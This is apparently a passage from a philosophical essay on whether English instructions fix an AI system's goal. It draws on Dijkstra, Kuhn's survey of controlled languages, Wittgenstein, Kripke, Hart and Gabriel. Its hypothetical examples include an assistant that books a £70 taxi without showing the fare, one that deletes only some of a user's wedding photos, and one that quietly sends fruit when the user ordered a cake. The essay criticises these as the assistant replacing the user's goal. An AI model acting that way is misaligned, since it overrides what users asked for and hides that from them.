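People can state almost any goal in English, but an English sentence often leaves open exactly which goal is meant. They can state far fewer goals in propositional logic, which joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", but each of its formulas has exactly one meaning. The contrast suggests that a language that can express more goals must specify each one less precisely. If so, letting users give a system goals in English widens their choice of goals but makes it less certain which goal they have set.

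Determinacy is a property of an instruction in its context, so claims about whole languages require a related notion, precision. A language is precise to the extent that its rules give each expression one meaning without help from context. The simplest version of the trade-off is that a more expressive language is always less precise.

### Dijkstra's case for formal symbols

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote the best-known attack on instructing machines in ordinary language, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, in the late 1970s. He argued that people working with formal texts need to follow only a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in a native language. He thought the "naturalness" of our own language comes down to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

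For example, "Keep every room warmer than every other room" sounds demanding but sensible. With *t*(*x*) for the temperature of room *x*, the formula is

∀*x* ∀*y* (*x* ≠ *y* → *t*(*x*) > *t*(*y*)).

In a house with a kitchen and a hall, each room would have to be warmer than the other. A program can find this contradiction before anyone adjusts the heating.

Dijkstra also doubted that an interface in ordinary language would save people work. An interface divides work between a person and a machine, but communicating across it adds more. Changing the interface can therefore increase the work on both sides, which he gave as the reason for a growing preference for "narrow interfaces". A form for booking a car, with boxes for the destination, the time and the maximum fare, is a narrow interface. A sentence is quicker to write, but the system has to infer what the sentence omits, and the user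 has to check the result.

Programmers show some sign of this extra checking. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), which argues against replacing formal languages entirely with natural ones, cites a 2025 survey by the website Stack Overflow. In it, 84% of respondents reported using AI tools, but more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). The survey doesn't measure how much work the checking takes, so it supports Dijkstra only weakly.

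Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in people's native languages would be as difficult to make as to use. Such machines now exist, but his two arguments don't depend on that guess. However, they don't establish a trade-off between expressiveness and determinacy. The formula about the rooms is easy to check because it follows exact rules, and a language with exact rules may still be able to state a great deal. Exact rules also don't catch every mistake. Roy Cook's misstatement of the winning entry in the number contest was precise but wrong, and Dijkstra accepted that a machine running a formal program could still carry out nonsensical instructions.

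### A scale from English to logic

Many controlled natural languages fall between English and logic. These are versions of a natural language with deliberately restricted vocabulary, grammar or meaning. Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, describes 100 based on English, the oldest from 1930. He rates each from 1 to 5 on precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. He bases the simplicity rating on how many pages an exact and complete description of the language would take, excluding its vocabulary.

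| Class | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly every sentence is vague, and most complex ones are ambiguous out of context | Lacks general statements with "every", or relations between things | Looks like symbols or code | As complex as a natural language |
| 2 | Less ambiguous, but software can't interpret it reliably | Has both | Uses natural words, but speakers typically can't follow it | Simpler, but still too complex to describe completely |
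| 3 | Software can interpret it reliably, with background knowledge or help from the user | Adds general if–then rules and negation | Not proper sentences, but speakers largely understand them | More than ten pages |
| 4 | A fixed procedure translates it into logic, though some conclusions need outside assumptions | Adds general statements about concepts and relations themselves | Natural sentences, but clumsy longer texts | Two to ten pages |
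| 5 | Each text has exactly one meaning | Anything that two people can communicate | Natural sentences and texts | One page |

English and propositional logic are at opposite ends of all four scales. Some of the other ratings are as follows.

| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
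| SBVR Structured English | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| E2V | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| US air traffic phraseology | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Formalized-English | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Aerospace companies write technical documents in Simplified Technical English, which has about 60 general rules, such as a ban on strings of more than three nouns. SBVR Structured English is for business rules. Attempto Controlled English looks like ordinary English ("Every continent that is not Antarctica contains at least 2 countries"), but software can translate it into logic. The same is true of E2V, which allows the sentence "Some artist does not despise every beekeeper". In ordinary English this could mean that the artist despises no beekeepers, or only that the artist doesn't despise all of them, but in E2V it has one meaning.

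In the first six rows, expressiveness falls as precision rises. Across all 100 languages, the rank correlation between the two is −0.66, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. This is substantial, but it is the weakest of the six correlations Kuhn reports. Precision correlates most strongly with simplicity (0.90), and its correlation with naturalness (−0.67) is about the same as with expressiveness.

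The correlation may largely reflect the designers' goals. About half of the languages are meant to help people understand or translate texts, and the other half to represent statements formally, with little overlap. The first group averages 2.0 for precision and 4.3 for expressiveness, while the second averages 4.4 and 2.3. The 100 languages also aren't independent, because more than 20 descend from Basic English (1930).

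The last two rows of the table do not fit the pattern. Air traffic controllers use several hundred fixed sentence patterns, which yield messages such as "taxiing aircraft right of runway". This language is neither precise nor expressive. Formalized-English is both, but it relies on brackets, variables and odd keywords, which make its more complex sentences look unnatural. Kuhn sees no strong dependency between any two of his scales, because it is easy to imagine languages that are high on both, low on both, or high on one and low on the other.

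However, every language in the survey with the top rating for expressiveness is rated only 1 or 2 for precision. No language in the survey could both express everything people communicate and be interpreted reliably by software.

### Precise languages with a wide range

Kuhn's scale also rates some languages lower than the range of goals they can state would suggest. The programming language COBOL scores only 2 for expressiveness, although a programmer can write any computation in it, given enough memory. Kuhn measures how directly a language can say something, following a convention from research on programming languages that a feature adds expressiveness if removing it would force the writer to reorganise the whole text.

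If expressiveness means the range of things a language can state, it can increase without any loss of determinacy. First-order logic adds variables, relations, "every" and "some" to propositional logic. It can state everything that propositional logic can and much more, and none of the old formulas gains a second meaning.

Set theory goes further. It adds to first-order logic a single relation, membership of a set, and some axioms about which sets exist. Mathematicians can define numbers, functions, probabilities and most of the rest of mathematics in these terms. The lamp robot's history, for instance, is a function *h* that gives a colour for each visit. The goal of lighting red infinitely often is

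∀*n* ∃*m* (*m* > *n* ∧ *h*(*m*) = red).

In words, after any visit there is a later one on which the lamp is red. The formula's grammar is unambiguous. Some other sentences of set theory are less clearly determinate. For example, the usual axioms don't settle whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and some philosophers think this question has no definite answer.

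Programs avoid that difficulty. A user could state a goal as a program that takes a record of what happened and returns "yes" or "no". Any test a computer can carry out could serve as a goal, from "the letter is posted" to "no two exams clash", and each program would still give one answer for each record.

As formal languages become more expressive, reasoning in them tends to become computationally harder. For any set of E2V sentences, an algorithm can determine whether they could all be true together, though it may take an impractically long time. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every set of sentences in first-order logic. A planner that accepts very expressive goals may therefore be unable to determine whether a goal is achievable, even though the goal has an exact meaning.

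These languages are precise about things that somebody has defined, but nobody has defined "a flat near the office" in set theory. A user could write `near(flat, office)`, but the formula would be only as definite as `near`. (Kuhn deliberately left how symbols connect to things in the world out of his precision scale, so an undefined term doesn't lower a language's rating.) Defining "near" as within 800 metres on foot would settle every case, but it would exclude a flat at 810 metres that the user would have taken. In English, the user can express the everyday concept, including its borderline cases, with the single word "near".

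This suggests a narrower claim, that determinacy trades off against brevity, ease of use, and coverage of everyday concepts that nobody has defined. The machinery manufacturer Caterpillar faced the first two trade-offs. In the early 1970s it introduced a restricted English for service manuals, with about 800 to 1,000 words and one defined meaning per word. Many of these meanings were so broad that mechanics had to rely on context. Caterpillar dropped the language in 1982, partly because it couldn't enforce the rules. The successor has about 70,000 terms with narrower meanings, and software that prompts writers to choose between senses. Both versions rate 5 for expressiveness, so Caterpillar narrowed the meanings without losing expressiveness, but it needed a much larger vocabulary and more work from its writers.

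### Why short messages are ambiguous

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that any efficient communication system will look ambiguous out of context, as long as context carries some information about meaning. The linguist Noam Chomsky has taken almost the opposite view, pointing to ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication.

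Suppose a hotel manager sends orders to the kitchen and the garage. The kitchen makes soup or salad, the garage washes or polishes a car, and all four orders are equally common. A code that works everywhere needs two digits:

| Order | Code for anywhere | Code that relies on the room |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 00 | 0 |
| Salad | 01 | 1 |
| Wash | 10 | 0 |
| Polish | 11 | 1 |

But the cook already knows that the order is for food, so the manager can use the same digit to mean something different in each room. On paper, "0" could mean soup or a car wash, but the cook and the mechanic each know which one is meant.

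In general, let *H*[*M*] be the uncertainty about the meaning *M* without context, and *H*[*M* | *C*] the average uncertainty once the context *C* is known. If the context is informative, then

*H*[*M*] > *H*[*M* | *C*].

In the hotel example, these are 2 bits and 1 bit. An efficient message supplies only the smaller amount, so a reader without the context lacks the rest.

Piantadosi and colleagues add a second argument, based on effort. Some words are easier to say and understand than others. If two meanings rarely occur in the same context, speakers can use the easy word for both and save the effort of using a harder one. For example, people are unlikely to confuse a "run" in baseball with a "run" in tights. If this argument is right, short and common words should have more meanings, and the researchers found this in English, German and Dutch. The prediction held less well for syllables,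 where the effect of length in German was the opposite of the one predicted. Sometimes people choose clarity over ease. Pilots say "Bravo" for B because letter names are easy to confuse over a bad radio.

The efficiency argument requires the speaker and the listener to share a code and use context in much the same way. If an order for soup goes to the garage by mistake, a mechanic who reads "00" can see that something is wrong, while one who reads "0" washes a car. The extra digit is redundant when the order reaches the right place, but it exposes the error when the order doesn't, much as Dijkstra wanted formal languages to do.

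Piantadosi and colleagues think that such confusion is rare enough between people to ignore as an approximation. Ignoring it is less safe between a user and a language model, because they may not share the same context. The hotel example also shows that brevity doesn't always make an instruction less determinate. The manager's "0" fully determines the order, but only for someone who knows which room it was meant for.

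### Contracts with gaps

Contracts, like instructions, can be incomplete, meaning that they don't settle what the parties must do in every circumstance. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to language models. A complete contract between a person and an AI system would align the system's behaviour with the person's objectives in every possible state of the world. According to the paper, this is infeasible in practice because there are too many situations to list and human values are hard to translate into a reward function.

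Even when the parties could add more clauses, doing so may cost more than it saves. Suppose each clause in a lease costs £50 to negotiate, and each problem the lease doesn't cover leads to a dispute costing £5,000. A burst pipe with a 1 in 20 chance of happening has an expected cost of £250, so the parties should include a clause for it. An event with a 1 in 1,000 chance has an expected cost of £5, so they should leave it out. If there are 500 such events, covering them all would cost £25,000 to save an expected £2,500. It is sensible to leave them all out, even though there is about a 39% chance that at least one will happen if they are independent.

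Gaps in a contract do even less harm when something outside the contract fills them. Statutes and courts supply terms that the parties didn't write, and the parties know from trade customs what to expect from each other. Someone who says "Clear the table" likewise relies on a general understanding that plates go in the kitchen and not in the bin.

But a gap in a lease can differ from the missing digit in the hotel. The manager knew whether he wanted soup or a clean car, and the recipient could infer the rest from the room. If a landlord and tenant never thought about bees in the chimney, they have no shared intention for a court to discover, so the court has to decide what would be reasonable. An AI system that meets an unforeseen case is in a similar position.

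### When English becomes the longer way

For a user who wants a particular shade of blue, three numbers giving its red, green and blue components may be shorter than any description in words. Wagner and colleagues generalise this in what they call a specificity crossover theorem. They define a task's specificity, σ, as the least information about what the user had in mind that an output must carry to be almost certainly acceptable. Suppose a tiled floor has 1,024 equally likely patterns. The task has a specificity of log₂ 1,024 − log₂ 256 = 2 bits if the user would accept any of 256 patterns, and 10 bits if only one will do.

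English has to serve for every subject, so it suits none of them perfectly. People seldom say "yellow banana", for example, because listeners assume the colour, although bananas in pictures are usually yellow. Wagner and colleagues call the resulting waste the translation gap, Δ. With *H* for the information in a complete output, and *R* for the formal language's own waste, the expected costs are

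English: at least σ + Δ

Formal language: *H* + *R*.

English therefore needs more bits than the formal language whenever σ is greater than *H* + *R* − Δ. This can happen only if the formal language wastes fewer bits than English, because σ is never greater than *H*. Suppose that for the floor Δ is 4 bits and *R* is 1 bit. The formal description always needs 11 bits. English needs at least 6 bits if 256 patterns are acceptable, but at least 14 if only one is. The English minimum reaches 11 bits when σ is 7 bits, which means the user would accept just eight of the patterns.

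The bound for English looks too high for very loose tasks. If any pattern will do, the user doesn't need to say anything, yet the formula still includes the whole translation gap. The result is more convincing for strict tasks, where the user has to describe the whole output.

The formal language in this comparison is the format of the output itself, such as the finished program or the exact picture. A formal goal language doesn't have to specify that much. The condition `cooked(chicken)` is precise, but it leaves open whether to use a pan or an oven. So the theorem shows when describing something in English takes more effort than producing it directly, but not that formal languages are unable to leave choices open.

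Users can also mix the two. A user who writes "Make the border a calm blue and the logo exactly 30, 144, 255" sets the logo's color exactly and gives the designer some freedom with the border. Wagner and colleagues recommend hybrid systems for this reason.

### Useful generality and missing conditions

Don Syme, who designed the programming language F#, replied to Dijkstra in *On Natural Language Programming* (2025). He contends that, with language models, well-written natural language is now enough to repeatedly guide computers through tasks that matter to people. In a second post, *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (2025), he compares the practice with constraint programming, in which the programmer states conditions and the computer looks for any solution that meets them. He thinks that what people call ambiguity is often "genuinely useful generality", and that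 the art is often in "specifying less, not more".

The traveller who wants to get to the airport by six shows why this can be good advice. If she asks for the 4.40 train and it is cancelled, her instruction can't be carried out, even though a taxi would have got her there. If she delegates the choice of vehicle, her request is more robust and no less clear. Dijkstra's argument doesn't count against this, since a formal condition can leave the same choice open.

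Now suppose she can spend at most £40 but forgets to mention it, and the assistant books a taxi for £70. This time the detail she left out was a condition the booking had to meet.

Whether she could have noticed this beforehand depends on why she left the budget out. If she has a figure in mind and thinks about fares, she can easily add "for under £40". If taxis to the airport have always cost her £25, she has no reason to mention a limit, and the omission matters only on the day of a rail strike. Alice left lava out of her reward function for the same reason.

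She may also have had no figure in mind. Wagner and colleagues describe latent preferences, which people discover only through interaction and feedback. A traveller might say she has no budget, then see a fare of £70 an hour later and realise that she minds paying it. If so, she could not have known by introspection, before typing the request, whether she was leaving a choice open or leaving out a condition.

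Ambiguous wording can be hard for speakers to notice too. Piantadosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers in which people describing objects said "small bat" to distinguish it from a larger one, but were much less likely to say "baseball bat" when the other bat was an animal. They may have expected context to make the meaning clear, or may not have noticed the second meaning because they already knew which bat they meant. Similarly, a traveller who always flies from the same airport could forget that her city has two.

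A longer instruction won't help her much with limits she can't foresee. If the assistant shows her the £70 fare before it books the taxi, she can discover that she has a budget while she can still take the train.

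## Filling in a goal and replacing it

An assistant that books the £70 taxi without showing the traveller the fare has decided for itself how much she was willing to pay, since she said nothing about money. A sceptic might conclude that the assistant pursued its own goal, a taxi at any price, and only appeared to take its goal from her. If this happens whenever an instruction leaves something open, a natural-language interface gives users much less control than it seems to.

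### The replacement argument

The sceptic's reasoning has five steps:

1. The user's words leave several goals admissible.
2. The system has to act on one of them.
3. The words don't choose which.
4. So something in the system chooses.
5. So the system pursues its own goal and not the user's.

Step 1 is true of many instructions, but step 2 is often false. The maintenance worker could comply with all four readings of the foreman's instruction without deciding which one the foreman meant. If no single plan satisfies every reading, or if every such plan is too expensive, a system that can ask questions can let the user choose.

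Step 3 depends on what we count as the words. A user who points at a draft and says "delete the old one" would have chosen other words without the gesture, so the gesture is part of what she communicated. The sceptic therefore can't count the readings of the bare sentence and then attribute all the narrowing to the system. Only the readings that remain possible in context matter, and there are usually fewer of those, though often still more than one.

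The move from step 4 to step 5 is the weakest part of the argument. The mercury in a thermometer rises because of a process inside the glass, but its height depends on the temperature of the room. Similarly, a system can choose between two interpretations of an instruction by an internal process whose result depends on what the speaker meant.

We can measure how far it does. Let *M* be the goal the user meant, *G* the goal the system pursues and *U* the instruction. Then

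*I*(*M*; *G* | *U*)

is the information that the system's choice carries about the user's goal beyond what the words already gave. Suppose half the people who say "Clear the table" want only the dishes removed and half want everything removed. A helper who tosses a coin scores 0 bits, as does one who always removes only the dishes. A helper who looks for clues, such as a tin of varnish, and is right nine times in ten about either kind of speaker scores 1 − *H*(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits. (Like channel capacity, this measure ignores which choice goes with which goal, so we also have to check that the choices agree with what the speakers meant.)

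All of these helpers go beyond the words, but only the one who looks for clues is trying to find the speaker's goal. The replacement argument therefore fails as a general proof, even though its conclusion is true of some systems.

### Plus and quus

A more radical sceptic denies that words fix a goal even when everybody agrees about what they mean. The classic example comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil has learned to write out series of numbers on request, and his teacher has tested him on numbers up to 1,000. She then tells him to continue the series "+2" beyond 1,000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. He believes he is going on in the same way as before. His earlier answers don't show that he is wrong, because they fit "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, and so on" just as well as "add 2".

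The teacher can say that she meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein accepts this, but points out that she needn't have thought of that step when she gave the order, and can't have thought of all the others. She could add that he should always write the next number but one, but they would then disagree about what that requires after 1000. Whatever the pupil writes, some interpretation of the rule will fit it.

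Saul Kripke developed this into a sharper puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, we are to imagine somebody who has never dealt with numbers as large as those in "68 + 57". She works out the answer as 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, defines it as follows:

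*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5 otherwise.

All her past sums fit both functions, since 20 and 30 make 50 either way. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5.

The sceptic allows her perfect knowledge of everything she has ever thought and done, and asks which of those facts made it true that she meant plus. She might have learned a general rule for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule as well. Her disposition to give the sum when asked doesn't help either, because some numbers are too long for her to add, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those. The sceptic also rejects answers that appeal to mental images, a special feeling of meaning plus, or the fact that plus is simpler than quus. He concludes that nobody ever means anything by a word. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and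 intolerable". He then offered a solution on Wittgenstein's behalf, which accepts that the facts the sceptic asked for don't exist but tries to show that we can still properly talk about meaning.

If the sceptic is right, the instruction "Add up the two invoices", given with invoices for £68 and £57, doesn't determine whether the system should report £125 or £5. Any reason to prefer £125 has to come from outside the instruction.

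But a formula is no better off. A programmer who distrusts English could write

total = invoice₁ + invoice₂,

which contains the very sign that the sceptic asked about. Defining "+" in set theory would replace it with other signs, and people have used each of those only a finite number of times too. Running the formula on a computer doesn't settle its meaning either. Real computers run out of memory and break down, so before we can treat a computer's output as showing what "+" means, we have to know which outputs are malfunctions. Wittgenstein noticed something similar about diagrams of machines. When we use one to work out how a machine will move, we ignore the possibility that its parts will bend, break or melt.

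The paradox therefore can't show that natural language fixes goals less well than formal language does. It doesn't support the replacement argument either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Paul Boghossian, explains that the sceptic's reasoning applies to anything with content, including thoughts. If that reasoning succeeds, the user never had a definite goal in mind for the system to replace.

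Wittgenstein also pointed out an ordinary distinction that the paradox doesn't affect. For a given *x*, people who have learned algebra all get the same value of *y* from *y* = *x*², but they can get different values from *y* ≠ *x*², which rules out only one. In this sense "post the letter" is more determinate than "cook food", and a user can rely on the difference without answering Kripke's sceptic.

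### Following a rule without interpreting it

Wittgenstein thought that the paradox rested on a misunderstanding. He said so immediately after stating it, and *The Paradox in PU § 201* reports a complaint by Kripke's critics that he used only the first half of the passage. If people could grasp a rule only by interpreting it, they would need a second interpretation to tell them how to apply the first, and so on without end. Since people do follow rules, they must have a way of grasping one that isn't an interpretation and that shows in what they do from case to case. Wittgenstein wanted to keep the word "interpretation" for replacing one expression of a rule with another. (The interpretation function of a goal-taking system is a broader idea. It covers whatever takes the system from words to a goal, whether or not any rewording happens on the way.)

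Wittgenstein's usual illustration is a signpost. A walker could in theory follow it in the opposite direction, but people use signposts in a regular way, and a signpost is in order if it does its job in normal circumstances. Similarly, an explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise happen, not every one that somebody could imagine. So the user with two invoices doesn't need to rule out quus.

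This reply also counts against step 4 of the replacement argument, the claim that something in the system chooses. Someone who adds 68 and 57 and writes 125 hasn't considered both plus and quus and then chosen plus. If nothing chose between the two, it makes little sense to say that the adder, human or mechanical, chose its own goal.

The reply's implications for machines are less clear. Wittgenstein said that training someone to react to a sign establishes only a causal connection between the sign and the action. For a person to be following the sign, there also has to be a custom of using it. The robot that learned to move down on reading "red" reacted to the word very reliably, but it wasn't doing what English speakers ask for when they say "red". Kripke similarly objected that a person's dispositions can't settle what they mean, because meaning is supposed to determine what the person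 should do and dispositions determine only what they will do. It is hard to say whether a language model takes part in the custom of using English or only reproduces its results. In either case, we can judge the model's behaviour by that custom, and the model can't change the standard by reacting differently.

### Rabbits and charity

W. V. Quine raised another doubt about meaning in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests this by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations and noting when people agree. But they would agree in the same situations if "gavagai" applied to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to parts of a rabbit that are still attached. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage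 and a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but first she has to translate "same", and she can keep any of the three meanings by choosing a suitable translation. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other.

This matters less for goals than it seems to. If somebody says "Fetch me a gavagai", a helper who brings a live rabbit has also brought a rabbit stage and a full set of attached rabbit parts, so the same plan satisfies every reading. The same holds for more complicated requests. Both manuals have to fit the speakers' reactions, including whether they would say yes if a helper showed them the result and asked if it was what they wanted, so the choice between manuals can't affect which results the user will accept. The choice between plus and quus can,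 because the user with the invoices will notice if the total is £120 short.

Quine added that translations can diverge less when a sentence is closely tied to what people can observe. A request for an elegant proof, for example, leaves more room for differing interpretations than a request for a rabbit.

The philosopher Donald Davidson studied how interpretation can begin when we need to know what a speaker believes to work out what she means, and vice versa. According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, he solved this problem with the principle of charity, under which the interpreter holds the speaker's beliefs constant while working out her meanings. Roughly, the interpreter assumes that she is mostly consistent and mostly right about her surroundings. Davidson thought nobody could interpret without doing this, so he didn't mean "charity" in the sense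 of kindness.

Quine had an earlier version of this idea. Word for word, the Spanish sentence "No hay nada" seems to mean that there is not nothing. A sensible translator treats "no" and "nada" as two halves of one negative instead of concluding that the speaker is illogical. When somebody answers a question with "Yes and no", we assume that they are taking the question in two senses.

If Davidson is right, every interpreter adds something to the words. This gives the sceptic some support, but the addition is an assumption about the speaker, and further evidence can correct it. Suppose a folder holds two copies of each photograph and a user says "Delete the duplicates". She presumably wants to keep one of each, and an assistant that assumes so has understood her better than one that deletes both.

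Charitable interpretation carries a risk, however, because interpreters judge what is reasonable by their own standards. Suppose a man asks an assistant to delete all his wedding photographs. Most people would never want this, so the assistant decides he means only the blurred ones. If he has just got divorced and meant all of them, the assistant has replaced his unusual goal with a common one. An assumption that helps with most users can therefore lead an assistant to replace the goals of users who are unlike them.

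### Vehicles in the park

A more moderate sceptic accepts that most cases are clear, and claims only that a system replaces the user's goal in the doubtful ones. Legal philosophers have argued about doubtful cases since *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic can't decide the debatable cases, because we can apply the rule logically to a bicycle only after we have decided whether a bicycle is a vehicle. Someone has to take responsibility for that decision, and Hart thought that a judge who does so makes a small piece of new law.

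He didn't think the judge's choice had to be arbitrary. He described a bad judge who notices that an ordinary car travels on land, can carry a person and moves under its own power, and treats these features as the definition of "vehicle" everywhere. That judge would have to ban an electric toy car and let in bicycles and aeroplanes, whatever the consequences. A better judge would decide with the rule's social aim in mind.

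Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that we need to know a rule's aim in easy cases too. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is clearly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule excludes it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that the example challenges Hart's core, not his penumbra.

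Fuller thought that an ordinary car is an easy case because we can see that it must stay out whether the rule protects quiet or protects people on foot. This resembles the worker's position with the valve and the pump, since two possible aims lead to the same decision. His explanation also suggests why other cases are harder:

| | If the aim is quiet | If the aim is safety |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy car | Keep it out | Keep it out |
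| Bicycle | Let it in | Probably keep it out |
| Truck on a pedestal | Let it in | Let it in |

The bicycle is a hard case because the two aims give different answers. For the truck they give the same answer, but it conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "vehicle". A third possible aim, keeping the park attractive, would make the truck a hard case too, because some people might consider the memorial an eyesore, as the opponents Fuller imagined did.

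Fuller's other example was a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, has fallen asleep sitting upright. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would be unfaithful to the law. If not, an admissible reading of an instruction need not be the most literal one. But an interpreter who may look past the words to the purpose has more power than one who may not, especially if the author never stated a purpose. Hart noted that when judges keep to the obvious meaning of a criminal law because they think it fairer, they too are following a social policy.

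Hart also described an alternative to his own view, on which the aims that guide judges are already part of the law, so judges discover what was "latent" in a rule and don't add to it. Ronald Dworkin, who later became the best-known defender of a view of this kind, denied that judges legislate in hard cases. He argued that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that these normally give one side a right to win even when competent lawyers disagree about which side that is. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a New York court held in 1889 that a man who had murdered his grandfather could not inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing, which Dworkin took to be part of the law already.

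This dispute bears on whether an instruction always has a right answer for a system to find. If Dworkin's account carries over, the user's purposes and past requests usually settle what the words leave open, and the system finds the answer rather than choosing it. If Hart's does, some instructions have no right answer in a new case until someone decides. A stranger who types one sentence gives the system far less to go on than the centuries of statutes and judgments Dworkin could draw on. Hart's account therefore seems closer to the truth for short instructions from new users, and Dworkin's becomes more plausible as the system learns a user's habits.

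Neither account supports the claim that the system pursues its own goal. A judge who keeps bicycles out to protect walkers serves the rule's purpose, even if the person who wrote the rule never thought about bicycles. Unlike most judges, an assistant can usually ask the author what they meant.

### The words, the intention or the user's interests

So far, "the user's goal" has meant what the user intended. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes this from other things an AI system could follow: the user's instructions, the preferences revealed by the user's behaviour, the preferences the user would have with better information, the user's interests, and moral values. The same request can lead to different actions depending on which of these the system follows.

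Gabriel reports fairly wide agreement among technical researchers that AI systems should not follow instructions in an extremely literal way. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is a well-known illustration. Your mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair, but you own an Outcome Pump, a device that makes some futures more likely than others. You show it a photograph of her and set it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way.

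Although the story is about wishes, the fatal instruction is given as a distance, not in English. You also shout "Get my mother out of the building!", but only for luck, since the pump can't understand speech. Like Alice's reward function, the distance is precise but leaves out something important, in this case whether your mother survives.

A genie that understood English could still make the same mistake if it took the words literally, because the explosion does get your mother out. But no competent speaker would take your shout as a request for an explosion, so that isn't an admissible reading. Literal obedience replaces the goal completely here, though it may look cautious because it seems to add nothing of the system's own.

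Yudkowsky says there are three kinds of genie: those for which no wish is safe, those that aren't very powerful or intelligent, and those to whom you can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should ...". That wish differs from "do what I have in mind", because what you should wish for may be something you have never wanted. A genie granting it has to work from your interests or values, so you have to trust its judgement about them as well as its understanding of what you said.

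Suppose a woman tells a shopping assistant to order a chocolate cake for Saturday, and the assistant orders a fruit basket instead because of her latest blood test. Even if it is right about her health and the fruit basket serves her interests, the assistant has replaced her goal, because ordering a fruit basket isn't a way of ordering a chocolate cake.

Gabriel notes that intentions can be faulty even when people express them clearly, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. These are serious reasons to look beyond what users intend, and good reasons for a system to warn a user or refuse a request. But they concern which goals a system should pursue, and don't show that the user had a better goal all along. An assistant that says it won't order the cake leaves the woman free to buy it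 herself, but if it quietly sends fruit, she won't know she needs to until Saturday. Hart made a similar distinction when he pointed out that "ought" needn't be a moral word. A poisoner whose victim survives can say that he ought to have given her a second dose, and we can agree that his plan required it without approving of the plan.

A user's interests can still help an assistant work out what she intends. If she had asked for "something sweet for Saturday", the blood test would be a reason to think she would prefer fruit. She could also make her interests part of the goal by asking for whatever is best for her health. Her past behavior is useful evidence too, but it can mislead. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of someone who clicks a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values. Her request for a cake is better evidence of what she wants on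 Saturday than her clicks are.

Intentions also cover more than people have consciously thought about. In Wittgenstein's example, someone says "Shew the children a game", and the other person teaches them to gamble with dice. The speaker can truthfully reply that she didn't mean that sort of game, even if dice had never crossed her mind. Wittgenstein takes such claims to describe what the speaker would have said if someone had asked her at the time. When an instruction leaves something out, a system can reasonably aim for what the user would have said if asked. That answer is a less reliable guide if the user would have had to think before giving it, or if it would have depended on how the system put the question. The traveller who has never considered what she would pay for a taxi may not have an answer for the system to find.

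### Four tests of replacement

The user's words and their context limit which goals a system may adopt, and the system should choose among those goals using evidence about what the user meant. It replaces the user's goal if it adopts one outside those limits or chooses without regard to what the user meant. Four tests can help show whether it has done so. Here, *i*(*u*, *c*) is the goal that the system derives from instruction *u* in context *c*.

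1. **Admissibility.** Could a competent speaker take *u* to state the goal *i*(*u*, *c*) in context *c*?
2. **Words.** If we keep *c* fixed and change *u* to an instruction that means something else, does the goal change to match?
3. **Evidence.** If we keep *u* fixed and change what *c* shows about the speaker's meaning, does the goal change to match?
4. **Correction.** If the user says that she meant something else, does the system drop its goal and adopt the one she describes?

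The helper with the table passes all four. Removing everything is a fair reading of "Clear the table", although the words favoured another reading and the helper chose this one only because of the varnish. The helper would have left the flowers if the speaker had said "Take the dishes away", or if there had been no varnish, and would put them back if she objected.

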